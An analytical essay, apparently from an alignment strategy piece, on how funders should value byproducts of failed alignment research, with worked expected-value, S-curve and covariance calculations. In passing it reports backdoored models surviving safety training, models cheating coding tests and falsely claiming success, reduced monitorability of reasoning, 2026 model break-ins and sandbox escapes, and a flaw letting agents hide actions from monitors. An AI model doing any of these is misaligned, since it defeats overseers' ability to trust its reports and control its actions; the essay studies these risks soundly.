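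Unlike the detector, a hard case can be useful even if powerful systems can't be controlled. Other teams can try their own methods on it, and finding that a method fails on paper can save them years of building. If simpler methods are enough, the problem it describes never comes up, so a hard case becomes more useful as alignment gets harder, within limits. Christiano treats a story of failure as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, and he accepts that real neural networks will not be as simple as the ones in his stories, so some of his hard cases may never occur in practice. He found a contradiction in one of them, because it required a computer to simulate in detail the physical world that contained the computer, though a more complicated version of the story survived.

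Trained people are another byproduct that can remain useful after a moonshot fails. A researcher who spent three years on the detector knows how models hide their reasons and how a promising test can mislead, and can apply that knowledge to a different approach. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few experts who can give feedback, which also makes it harder to train AI systems to do the research. Anyone who can tell good alignment research from bad would be valuable in several scenarios.

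But people need time to retrain, so their skills may be worth little if powerful AI arrives within a few months. They may also keep the agenda's assumptions. If ten researchers from the team join other laboratories and all believe that a system's stated reasons are a good guide to its plans, their mistakes will be correlated, as the software teams' mistakes are.

### Whether difficulty can be seen in advance

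Evidence that alignment is hard has value only if researchers find it in time. Some people in the field argue that they should, because how hard alignment is has little to do with how hard it is to find that out. They give two reasons. The underlying causes of failure, such as deception or poor generalisation, may appear in small systems that people can study safely. And if alignment is extremely hard, researchers should find it easier to prove strong results about why, or to demonstrate particular failures.

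Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues gave an ordinary model a "backdoor", a hidden fault that makes it misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in a prompt. Standard safety training, including RLHF, could fail to remove the fault. The experiment is much weaker evidence about whether such faults arise by themselves, because the researchers planted this one.

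Christiano also counts the results that explain why P versus NP is hard to solve as consolation prizes. Mathematicians took decades to find them. An explanation that takes that long to find is no use as a warning if powerful AI is only a few years away.

Bowkis and colleagues give the strongest reason to doubt the claim. They distinguish knowingly failing to find a solution from producing research that looks convincing but contains unnoticed errors. Only a known failure leaves usable evidence. Undetected errors come from tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and alignment is hard partly because it involves so many such tasks. The people who would report a failure then think they have succeeded, so the difficulty goes unnoticed too.

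Current models already behave badly on hard tasks. According to developers' own reports, collected by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29%. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but that may change as tasks become harder to check.

Small models can reveal a flaw in time if it exists at every size, but they may look fine if the flaw appears only in systems more capable than their overseers.

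This affects how much we can learn from the detector's misses on large models. The earlier calculation put the probability of a very hard world at 65% after such misses, assuming they would occur in 60% of very hard worlds. If the figure were 20%, the probability would rise only to 39%. The two rates are also rough estimates of how useful the evidence is as a byproduct, since it is useful only if the sign appears. A usefulness of 0.2 to 0.6 is far higher than a detector's is likely to be in a very hard world, but well below 1.

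### The view that almost nothing carries over

Some researchers think we are in the very hard world, and that nearly all current techniques will be useless on systems much smarter than people. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth compares the field to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He had hoped that the field would settle on shared methods and then progress much faster, but he has basically given up that hope.

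Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. This would probably break many of the system's alignment properties at once, so many techniques could fail together. Some critics go further and say that planted faults, research on generalisation and methods like debate are useless even for building AI systems that could take over alignment research. They do allow that alarming demonstrations of danger might still help to persuade politicians.

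Carlsmith replies that the techniques only need to work on AI systems about as good as the best human alignment researchers, which is an easier target than superintelligence, and that those systems could then help with the rest. A detector that fails on superintelligence might still catch errors in the research of these earlier systems. This reply is weak if abilities jump past that stage too quickly for anyone to use it. Bowkis and colleagues raise another problem, which is that AI-written research could mislead people even if the AI isn't trying to.

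Carlsmith also considers the objection that aligning a superintelligence requires an extremely deep understanding that experiments cannot provide. He agrees that it requires a deep understanding, but points out that engineers learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors mostly with theories they could test. Critics can answer that a deceptive system, unlike a rocket, might learn to pass its tests.

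The streetlight story explains why researchers might choose the wrong problems, but it doesn't show that any particular technique will stop working. To show that, a critic has to name a condition the technique needs and explain why that condition won't hold. Soares does this for techniques that depend on abilities growing gradually. His argument is much weaker against findings and trained people, which don't depend on gradual growth in the same way.

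Most of the disagreement is about how likely a very hard world is. Carlsmith could accept that the detector would almost certainly fail in such a world and still think that world is unlikely. A funder who agrees with Wentworth should raise the previous section's 25% probability of a very hard world and can leave the detector's usefulness there close to zero. Also lowering its usefulness in easier worlds would count the same worry twice.

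### The detector's usefulness

The example uses these figures for the chance that the detector does its job under each cause:

| Failure cause | Condition that was missing | Does the detector need it? | Usefulness (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-specific flaw | Training can tie reasons to words | Partly | 0.6 |
| Time ran out | Enough time to finish the work | Partly | 0.5 |
| Alignment very hard | People can check a more capable system | Yes | 0.05 |
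| Simpler methods sufficed | Other methods fall short | No | 0.9 |

The 0.6 figure allows for models whose stated reasons are too loosely connected to their behaviour for a mismatch to mean anything. It also allows for failures caused by lost funding or high costs, which would leave the detector largely intact.

If time ran out, the detector exists, but the team had no chance to adapt it to the strongest systems. The detector needs readable reasoning, which newer models may not provide as clearly. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that people were substantially less able to monitor the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. The 0.5 means the detector has an even chance of still working.

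The estimate is 0.05 rather than zero because the team might use the detector on the weaker systems that come before a dangerous one, and might catch something that changes what developers do next. A reader who expects abilities to jump without warning would put it at zero. If simpler methods were enough, systems would be honest and easy to monitor, and the detector would work almost perfectly but find very few false reasons.

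## Judging how much a working byproduct would matter

Even a detector that nearly always works may prevent almost nothing, so the third judgement is the byproduct's leverage, meaning how much it would lower the risk under each cause of failure if it worked.

A byproduct's leverage depends mostly on what would happen without it. If things would go well anyway, it has little risk to remove. If many other things are going wrong, fixing one of them may not change the outcome. Leverage is therefore highest when the outcome is still open, and people disagree about whether it is still open in a very hard world.

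### The S-shaped curve

Alignment researchers often picture this as an S-shaped curve. The horizontal position, x, stands for everything that helps, such as good research, careful developers and time. The height, p, is the chance of a good outcome. The curve is nearly flat at the bottom, rises steeply in the middle and flattens again near the top. The usual formula is the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

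At x = 0 the chance of a good outcome, p, is 50%. Each increase of 1 in x multiplies the odds of a good outcome by e, about 2.7, whatever the starting value. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1.) The gain in p does depend on the starting value, because the slope of the curve is p(1 − p). A small increase in x raises p by roughly the size of the increase times p(1 − p).

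The table shows this for a tool that improves the odds by 10%:

| Chance of a good outcome without the tool | p(1 − p) | Gain from the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.4 points |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.8 points |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.2 points |

The same tool is worth about twelve times as much when the chance of a good outcome is 50% as when it is 2%. It is worth as little when a good outcome is almost certain as when it is very unlikely.

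People who agree that alignment is very hard can still disagree about leverage, because it depends on how far left on the curve that difficulty moves a world. Each tool matters more than before if the chance of a good outcome falls from 95% to 50%, but less if it falls from 95% to 2%.

The shape of the logistic curve is an assumption, since nobody has measured it. It fits best when tools can partly replace each other, so that each one matters less once the others have made the world fairly safe. But some tools have no replacement. Suppose a good outcome needs four separate things: a technique that works, developers willing to pay for it, enough time, and governments able to restrain anyone who refuses to use it. If each has an independent 50% chance, the chance of all four is about 6%. Raising the first from 50% to 60% adds 1.25 points. If the other three were each 90% likely, the same improvement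 would add 7.3 points. A technical byproduct of this kind matters more whenever politics goes better, but on the logistic curve that would be true only in the lower half.

### Betting on the easier worlds

Some people conclude that researchers should act as if alignment is easy, because if it is hard, humanity is doomed anyway. They call this "playing to your outs", a term from card games, where a player who is far behind plans around the few cards, or "outs", that could still win them the game.

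This can be right as a claim about leverage. If the chance of a good outcome in the very hard world is 1%, a tool that works only there removes almost no risk. A funder then does better to buy a tool that works elsewhere, even if they think the very hard world is the most likely one.

In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that in practice people tend to change the belief as well. His essay argued that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should aim to "die with dignity". He thought people who assume away one unpleasant fact go on to assume away the next. Someone who relies on three convenient assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, has a plan that applies in less than 3% of possible worlds. Yudkowsky would allow one such assumption at most. He expected that if humanity did survive, it would be because people had kept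 working on their real situation and were ready when some part of it turned out to be easier than they thought.

*Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* describes a small test of this habit. Three junior alignment researchers each had to plan a complete solution to a level of a puzzle game before making a move. Three times each, they decided that the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption held, gave that assumption about a 70% chance, and turned out to be wrong. If their estimates had been accurate, the chance of being wrong all nine times would have been less than 1 in 30,000. A later group, which included more experienced and more pessimistic people, did better.

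The sample is tiny, and designers make puzzles counterintuitive on purpose. But a moonshot team could easily make this mistake. When a team's detector would matter only if alignment is manageable, the team has a reason to overestimate the chance that it is manageable, so a funder should get that probability from someone else.

Jeffrey Ladish, who shared much of Yudkowsky's outlook, replied to his framing in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He thought the strategy was right but the slogan was depressing. Since nobody has a winning plan, he thought playing to your outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for one, or for talented researchers, or for policies that allow more time. It does not mean betting on one unlikely scheme. He also thought it reasonable to work on one thing that any successful plan would need, even if the rest of the plan seems unlikely to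 come together.

Commenters objected that a card player can often work out which cards would win (their "outs"), whereas nobody knows all the ways that AI could go well. Someone who plays to the outs they can think of may ruin other outs without noticing. Ladish replied that he didn't know of any outs, but thought he knew some things that they might require. This gives funders a reason to prefer byproducts that many plans could use, such as trained researchers, over a tool that fits only one.

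Yudkowsky measures "dignity" in log odds of survival, the x of the curve, so a 10% improvement in the odds counts the same whether the chance of survival is 2% or 50%. This may help people stay motivated when the chances look terrible, but it would mislead a funder choosing between worlds, because people care about whether they survive, and that depends on p. Yudkowsky's effort seems to have followed p. He wrote that he worked hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, and that he had since eased off.

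### Working on the hard case

Other researchers keep working on the case where alignment is very hard because they think it is likely and have a plan for it. They multiply the probability of each case, hard and easy, by the good they could do in it, then compare the results. For example, a researcher who gives the hard case 70% and expects to remove 0.2 points of risk there gets 0.14. If the same researcher gives the easy case 30% and could remove 0.3 points there, the result is 0.09, so working on the hard case does more expected good.

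The reasoning is sound, but it depends on having a plan that could work in a hard world. The detector's team doesn't have one, and its tool has a usefulness of 0.05 in that world. Critics also dispute the probability of a hard world, arguing that language models' grasp of human values makes it less likely than it once seemed. Defenders of the estimate answer that a model can understand what people want without wanting it.

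A third position, which Wentworth's argument supports, is that hard worlds matter most because easy ones need no help. Some of its supporters add that the most valuable worlds to think about are those where alignment is somewhat hard but still manageable. The argument depends mostly on this qualification, because leverage on the curve rises from easy to somewhat hard worlds, then falls again as alignment becomes nearly impossible.

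A more hopeful view is that humanity is not stuck at the bottom of the curve, even without great progress in alignment research. In one version, the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is above 10% even if the field stops growing and has no surprising insights. The argument is that AI systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align using accurate feedback, intensive testing and "watchdog" models that look for danger in other models. Those systems could then do alignment research in large numbers, produce a demonstration of danger that persuades governments, or find and fix security holes faster than attackers can use them.

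Its supporters consider three objections and think each is less than 50% likely to be right. Abilities might jump past the human level too fast for anyone to use the first stage, human-level ability might not be possible without dangerous ambitions, or a few misaligned systems might defeat many aligned ones. If each objection has an independent 40% chance of being right, there is a 78% chance that at least one is. The remaining 22% is still on a steep part of the curve, where p(1 − p) is 0.17, so the objections don't defeat the view. But one argument for it has weakened. Supporters originally counted it in the view's favour that the most capable models had learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning.

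But 22% is an average over worlds of every difficulty, and a byproduct's leverage in a very hard world depends only on the chance of a good outcome in that world. At levels 8 to 10 of Martin's scale, abilities jump or no technique is enough, so the first stage of the hopeful argument fails. Someone can put the overall chance of a good outcome at 70% and the chance in a very hard world at 1% without contradiction.

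### Dividing the work

Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, one simple rule is to divide research in proportion to the probability of each level of difficulty. Someone who gives 75% to "hard", 20% to "easy" and 5% to "solved by default" would put 75% of the field's labour into the hard case. The rule guards against everyone working on the difficulty they think most likely while nobody develops the modest method that would have been enough. Its supporters allow exceptions, such as for researchers who could make progress only on the easier problem.

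Applied literally, the rule also gives 5% of the labour to a world that needs none. An economist would instead divide researchers so that the last one in each world does equal expected good, allowing for that world's probability. Under any other division, moving a researcher from one world to another would do more expected good.

The two rules can agree. Suppose that each doubling of the effort aimed at a world removes a fixed number of points of risk there. Then the best share for each world is proportional to its probability times that number:

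share of effort ∝ P(world) × points removed by each doubling

If a doubling is worth the same in the hard and easy worlds and nothing in the third, the hard world gets 79% and the easy one 21%, close to what the proportional rule gives. If a doubling is worth ten times as much in the easy world as in the hard one, the hard world gets 27% and the easy one 73%. So using the proportional rule amounts to assuming that leverage is the same in every world, which is the point in dispute.

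Both calculations also assume that returns diminish from the start. On the lower part of the S-shaped curve they grow, so when a good outcome is unlikely in every world, splitting effort evenly can be the worst way to use it. Suppose two equally likely worlds both start at x = −4, where the chance of a good outcome is 1.8%, and the field can add 4 units of effort in total. Splitting the effort evenly raises the chance to 12% in both worlds. Putting it all into one raises the chance to 50% there and leaves the other at 1.8%, for an average of 26%.

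A single funder rarely controls enough of the field's effort for this to matter, and can ask what the next grant would add to what others are already doing. Olah's advice, as reported in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, is similar. He would support any method that goes beyond the present margin of safety research, by which he means work that would not otherwise get done and that lowers the risk in some scenario. In 2023 Martin placed the techniques in use between levels 2 and 3, with substantial research on levels 4 to 6, so the least crowded work was for the harder levels. Martin also warned against misjudging the level, because a technique too weak for the real difficulty still makes a system look aligned and makes it easier to sell, which hides the problem and speeds up development.

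### Whether anyone acts on a warning

How much a correct and timely finding that alignment is very hard would matter depends on what people do about it, so an estimate of its leverage should include their response.

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay gives a bleak forecast in which researchers who study a model's inner workings warn that it might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what they should do, and nobody knows. Since the warning is uncertain and rivals are close behind, the managers carry on, and soon the warning sign disappears. Yudkowsky thought that even if the most careful companies stopped, another would build the dangerous system perhaps a year later.

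Events in 2026 allow a partial check. In February, according to Transformer, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Yudkowsky described this kind of competitive pressure. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

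This time, companies did slow down. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. At the end of that month, it halted the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back.

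The September pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI used it to cut its training systems off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to escape. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October. Outside evaluators had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

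On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start training its next frontier model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. He said no specific incident prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees would move from frontier work to projects that include alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delays costly, and he announced them less than two weeks after the company went public.

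So warnings can change what developers do, and Yudkowsky's forecast was too bleak about that. But OpenAI paused after break-ins that had already happened, and its engineers could find the faults and repair them. If records showed the detector missing more false reasons as models grew, there would be no victim and no repair available. OpenAI's pauses also lasted only days or weeks, whereas a world where alignment is very hard would require a halt of years.

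Amodei's position leaves open whether Anthropic would agree to a pause. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as saying that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but also reports him saying that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. If the company means this, evidence that alignment is difficult could matter a great deal to it. Nobody has yet had to test that commitment, and the February change shows that a promise to pause can be withdrawn.

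The leverage of the team's evidence depends on how much more likely it makes a long halt. As a rough example, suppose that a good outcome has a 1.3% chance in the very hard world and that a long halt would raise it to 10%, a gain of 8.7 points. If the evidence makes such a halt 2 percentage points more likely, its leverage is about 0.17 points, and if it makes a halt 10 percentage points more likely, its leverage is about 0.87 points. The gain is large because a long halt multiplies the odds by more than eight, which moves the world well away from the flat end of the curve. The leverage is zero if nobody would halt whatever the evidence, or if someone else's evidence would lead to a halt anyway.

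### The detector's leverage

The detector can prompt a halt only if it fails in an informative way, so a working detector helps by slightly improving the odds of a good outcome. The example assumes an improvement of 8%, or 2.5% if time ran out, because developers would then have little time to use the detector.

| Failure cause | Chance of a good outcome without the detector | Improvement in the odds | Leverage (L) |
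|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-specific flaw | 93% | 8% | 0.5 points |
| Time ran out | 80% | 2.5% | 0.4 points |
| Simpler methods sufficed | 99.4% | 8% | 0.05 points |
| Alignment very hard, outcome still open | 50% | 8% | 2.0 points |
| Alignment very hard, nearly lost | 1.3% | 8% | 0.1 points |

These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented. The very hard world has two readings because people disagree about it too widely for one number. Someone who expects governments and developers to notice the danger and slow down could defend 50%, while someone who expects them to race on, or who thinks no technique would be enough, could defend 1.3%. The same detector's leverage differs by a factor of 20 between the two readings.

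The detector can matter more in the very hard world than after an agenda-specific flaw even if humanity's chance there is far from 50%. It adds 0.5 points when that chance is either 7% or 93%, and more at any chance in between. A funder choosing between the readings can therefore ask whether humanity would have more than a 7% chance in a world where most known approaches fail.

The table leaves out the harm of false reassurance. Suppose a misleading clean result from a failing detector would worsen the odds by as much as a working detector improves them. Then the detector does more harm than good in the very hard world, where it fails 95% of the time, if those failures mislead developers more than about 5% of the time. Both the harm and the benefit are about 20 times larger on the reading where the outcome is still open than on the reading where the world is nearly lost.

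## Combining the judgements, and where averages go wrong

The running example now has a probability, a usefulness and a leverage for every cause of failure. Combining them takes only multiplication and addition, but a funder who averages before multiplying can get nearly double the right answer.

### The formula

An agenda either reaches its main goal or misses it, so its expected value has two parts:

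total value = P(success) × M + P(failure) × Σ [P(cause | failure) × u × L]

M is the number of points that success would take off the chance of catastrophe. Σ means "add up over the causes", and P(cause | failure) is the probability of a cause given that the agenda failed. Under each cause, the byproduct has probability u of working and removing L points, and otherwise removes none, so on average it removes u × L points. The causes must cover every failure without overlapping, or the sum will miss some value or count it twice.

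M is an average over the worlds where the agenda succeeds, which are mostly the less dangerous ones. The team's chance of success is 1% in a very hard world and 6.3% elsewhere, so about 95% of successes happen in the easier worlds. Under the figures behind the detector's leverage, the risk of catastrophe in those easier worlds is only about 10% to begin with. Even a complete success would therefore remove no more than about 12 to 15 percentage points of risk on average. The example uses 10 for M, so the first part of the formula is 5% × 10 = 0.5 points.

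The table works out the second part, on the reading where the outcome in a very hard world is still open.

| Failure cause | Probability | u | L | u × L | Probability × u × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-specific flaw | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.1200 |
| Time ran out | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.0500 |
| Alignment very hard | 0.25 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.0250 |
| Simpler methods sufficed | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.0045 |
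| Average or total | 1.00 | 0.4675 | 0.805 | | **0.1995** |

If the agenda fails, the detector is worth 0.1995 points. The whole agenda is worth 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1995, or about 0.69 points, and the detector accounts for a little over a quarter of that.

If a very hard world is nearly lost, only its leverage changes, from 2.0 to 0.1. Its row then contributes 0.00125 instead of 0.025, which makes the detector worth 0.176 and the agenda worth 0.67.

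The formula assumes that a detector that doesn't work does no harm. To allow for false reassurance, a funder can subtract a third product from each row: the chance that the detector fails, times the chance that its failure misleads developers, times the damage. Suppose that a fifth of its failures in the very hard world mislead developers and that each of these does 2 points of damage. The value in that row falls from 0.10 to −0.28, and the detector's total falls by half, to about 0.10. The calculations below leave this harm out, so they overstate the detector's value.

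### Averaging over the wrong worlds

The formula uses only the detector's value in worlds where the agenda fails. If a funder asked the team what the detector is worth on average, the answer would also include worlds where the agenda succeeds.

Suppose the detector is worth 0.4 points in the worlds where the agenda succeeds, because models' stated reasons are reliable enough there for a mismatch to be informative. Its average value over all worlds is then 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1995, or 0.2095. The right figure is 0.1995, its value in the worlds where the agenda fails, so using the average makes the funder overstate the detector's value by 0.01 points, or 5%.

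The size of this error follows from a line of algebra. Call the chance of success p, the byproduct's value after success S and its value after failure F:

[p × S + (1 − p) × F] − F = p × (S − F)

For a long shot, p is tiny, so the error is usually tiny, just as a single failure barely changed the probability of a very hard world. The error becomes serious for a moonshot only if the byproduct is worth many times more after success than after failure. If the detector were worth 2 points after success, the error would be 0.09, nearly half of the true value. For an ordinary project with an even chance of success, even the original figure of 0.4 would give an error of 0.10.

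Putting the 0.4 into the second part of the formula can also count it twice, because M should already include everything the agenda achieves if it succeeds.

### Multiplying two correct averages

A far larger error is possible even if the funder looks only at failures. Suppose the funder asks the team how likely the detector is to work if the agenda fails, and how much a working detector would matter. The team averages over the four causes of failure and correctly answers 47% and 0.8 points. Multiplying the unrounded averages, 0.4675 and 0.805, gives 0.376 points, but the detector is worth 0.1995.

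The gap is the covariance of usefulness and leverage, which measures whether the two rise together across the causes or one falls as the other rises. Write ū and L̄ for the two averages. For each cause, multiply the amount by which u exceeds ū by the amount by which L exceeds L̄, then average the results over the causes:

Cov(u, L) = average of (u − ū) × (L − L̄)

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. The average of u × L̄ is ū × L̄, and so is the average of ū × L, so three of the four terms combine into a single −ū × L̄:

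Cov(u, L) = average of (u × L) − ū × L̄

Moving the last term to the other side gives the rule:

average of (u × L) = ū × L̄ + Cov(u, L)

The product of the averages is therefore right only if the covariance is zero. In the example it is strongly negative:

| Failure cause | u − ū | L − L̄ | Probability × both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-specific flaw | +0.1325 | −0.305 | −0.016 |
| Time ran out | +0.0325 | −0.405 | −0.003 |
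| Alignment very hard | −0.4175 | +1.195 | −0.125 |
| Simpler methods sufficed | +0.4325 | −0.755 | −0.033 |
| Covariance | | | **−0.177** |

Subtracting 0.177 from 0.376 gives the true value, 0.199. All four rows are negative because the detector has below-average leverage wherever it is more likely than average to work. The very hard world accounts for about 70% of the correction. It contributes more than half of the average leverage but only an eighth of the detector's true value.

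Multiplying the averages gives the wrong result because it pairs the usefulness in each world with the leverage in every world. For example, it pairs the usefulness of 0.9 from the world where simpler methods sufficed with the leverage of 2.0 from the very hard world. No world has both values, yet the pair adds 0.045 to the product (0.10 × 0.25 × 0.9 × 2.0). The two worlds actually contribute less than 0.03 in total.

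If the very hard world is nearly lost, the error has the opposite sign. The average leverage drops to 0.33 and the product of the averages to 0.154, below the true value of 0.176. The detector still almost never works in the very hard world, but success there would now achieve little, so the detector tends to work where success matters more. The covariance is +0.021.

The covariance crosses zero when the leverage in the very hard world is about 0.31 percentage points. An 8% improvement in the odds gives that leverage when the chance of a good outcome is about 4%. Anyone who thinks humanity's chance in a very hard world is appreciably higher than 4% should expect the product of averages to overstate the detector's value.

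### The flaw of averages

Sam Savage calls this kind of mistake the flaw of averages. In his 2009 book *The Flaw of Averages*, he sums it up as "Plans based on average assumptions are wrong on average". In one of his examples, a company expects to sell 100,000 microchips a year, builds a plant that can make exactly that many, and projects a profit of $10 million. If demand is lower, profit falls, but if demand is higher, profit doesn't rise because the plant can't make more chips. The average profit is therefore less than $10 million, even though the forecast of average demand was right.

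The general principle is called Jensen's inequality. Savage (2026) explains in *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta* that the average result of a nonlinear function is not the result for the average inputs.

The funder's mistake most resembles the "Scholtes Revenue Fallacy", which Savage describes in a chapter of that name. His example is a bank whose income from a loan is the balance times the margin, which is the difference between the interest rate the bank charges and the rate it pays. An account with a balance of $600 and a margin of 6% brings in $36 a year, or $11 after $25 of overhead. If those are the averages for all accounts, the average profit is not necessarily $11.

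Suppose, though, that half the customers are reliable and owe $1,100 at a margin of 2%, and the other half are risky and owe $100 at 10%. The averages are still $600 and 6%. But each reliable customer brings in $22 and each risky one $10, so after overhead the bank loses $3 on the first and $15 on the second, an average loss of $9. The customers who owe the most pay the lowest margin, just as the detector works least often where it would matter most. Savage's online list of such errors, *The Seven Thirteen Deadly Sins of Averaging*, includes the case of a company that makes a good profit on its average product and still loses money overall.

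*Reading notes* (2013), a blogger's summary of the book, quotes the rule for the direction of the error. If the two numbers move in opposite directions, the average of their product is below the product of their averages, and if they move together, it is above. The microchip plant's limited capacity could only lower the average profit, but the error in a product can go either way, so a funder must find out how the two numbers are related to know which.

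Links between uncertain numbers can be easy to miss because each number looks reasonable by itself. In 2003 the restaurant chain Red Lobster offered customers all the crab legs they could eat, and lost money when they ate far more than managers expected. Savage suspects that someone had calculated the profit from the average number of customers, the average number of helpings and the average price of crab. But the promotion was large enough that high demand could push up the price of crab, so high demand and high prices were likely to occur together.

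### A forecast that changed

Election forecasters made a related mistake in 2016. Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium gave Hillary Clinton a 93% chance of winning, and later published a corrected figure. He explained afterwards that polls have two kinds of error. Sampling error arises because a pollster reaches only some of the voters, and combining many polls shrinks it to a fraction of a point. Systematic error shifts a whole set of polls in the same direction, and combining them does not reduce it.

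Wang had set the systematic error at less than 1 percentage point, but it turned out to be about 2. By his measure Clinton led by 1.1 points, a lead that a shared polling error of 2 points could erase. He calculated that the larger figure would have lowered her chance of winning to 68%. He had chosen the smaller figure in the spring, when it did not seem to matter much, and neglected to revisit it.

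*Election forecasting updating error* (Gelman, 2016) describes a similar mistake in a forecast Gelman made with a collaborator. Their model allowed polling errors in different states to be related, though perhaps not strongly enough, but it didn't do the same for errors in their estimates from early voting. When the polls and the early votes both pointed to Clinton, the model gave their agreement far too much weight and put her chance of winning too close to 100%.

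The forecasters' case is only partly like the detector's. A candidate's expected lead is a weighted sum of poll results, and the average of a sum is the same whether or not its parts are related. Shared errors therefore did not change the expected lead, only how far the result might stray from it. The detector's value is a product, so a relation between its parts changes the average itself. A funder with several byproducts is in the forecasters' position if the byproducts' values simply add. The expected total is then the same however closely the byproducts' failures are related, but the chance of ending up with nothing may be much higher when they are closely related.

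Estimates of AI risk often multiply probabilities too. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model that treats humanity's protection from AI as a series of layers, and argues that the relations between the layers make catastrophe more likely than it first appears. The covariance rule explains how that can happen, and also why separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

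### Choosing between two agendas

The covariance can change which agenda a funder prefers. Suppose a second team has the same chances of success and of each kind of failure, but its main byproduct is a group of trained researchers who can move to other projects. They have a 30% chance of making a difference whatever the cause of failure, and if they do, they remove as many points as a working detector would.

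Because the researchers' usefulness never varies, its covariance with leverage is zero, and multiplying the averages gives exactly the right answer for them.

| Very hard world | Detector, averages multiplied | Detector, cause by cause | Trained researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome still open | 0.376 | 0.1995 | 0.2415 |
| Nearly lost | 0.154 | 0.176 | 0.099 |

A funder who multiplies averages would choose the detector whether the very hard world is nearly lost or its outcome is still open. Judged cause by cause, the detector is better only if that world is nearly lost. If the outcome is still open, the researchers are better, because leverage there is 2.0 and they have a 30% chance, compared with 5% for the detector.

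Funding the researchers is better than funding the detector when leverage in the very hard world exceeds about 1.33 points, which happens when humanity's chance there is above about 22% but not close to 100%. A funder unsure which of the two readings is right should prefer the researchers if the outcome is more than about 65% likely to still be open.

Holding the researchers' usefulness constant at 30% is a simplification, since they may not have time to retrain if powerful AI arrives early. If their usefulness were only 10% in that case, their value would fall to about 0.22, which is still higher than the detector's if the outcome is open.

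But the difference between the byproducts is small compared with the value of success. If the outcome is open, the researchers' advantage is 0.042 points after a failure, or 0.04 once the funder allows for the 5% chance that the agenda succeeds. With M at 10 points, raising the detector team's chance of success from 5% to 5.4% would cancel that advantage. Byproducts should therefore decide between two moonshots only if the two are otherwise almost equally good.

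### How many causes are enough

Distinguishing four causes was enough to correct a large error, but some of the causes contributed much more to the correction than others. The table gives the detector's value before the outcome is known, for a funder who distinguishes fewer causes and uses the average usefulness and leverage within each group.

| Causes distinguished | Estimated value |
|---|---|
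| None | 0.376 |
| Very hard; everything else | 0.210 |
| Very hard; simpler methods sufficed; everything else | 0.198 |
| All four | 0.1995 |

Separating the very hard world from everything else removes 94% of the error. Separating the agenda-specific flaw from lost time hardly changes the result, because the detector's usefulness and leverage are nearly the same in both. Merging two causes adds no error if either usefulness or leverage is the same in both. Otherwise, the error equals the covariance between usefulness and leverage within the merged group, times the group's probability. So a funder should split a cause when both usefulness and leverage vary a lot within it.

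The very hard world might be worth splitting because usefulness and leverage could vary together within it. Some people expect that if alignment is hard, AI progress will tend to be slow, because the same obstacles slow both. Slower progress would give developers more time to use the detector on weaker systems and leave the outcome more open, raising both usefulness and leverage. Suppose half of the very hard world has a usefulness of 0.09 and a leverage of 2.0, and the other half has 0.01 and 0.1. Compared with using the averages of 0.05 and 1.05, splitting adds a little under 0.01 points to the detector's value, a correction of about 5% that most funders could ignore.

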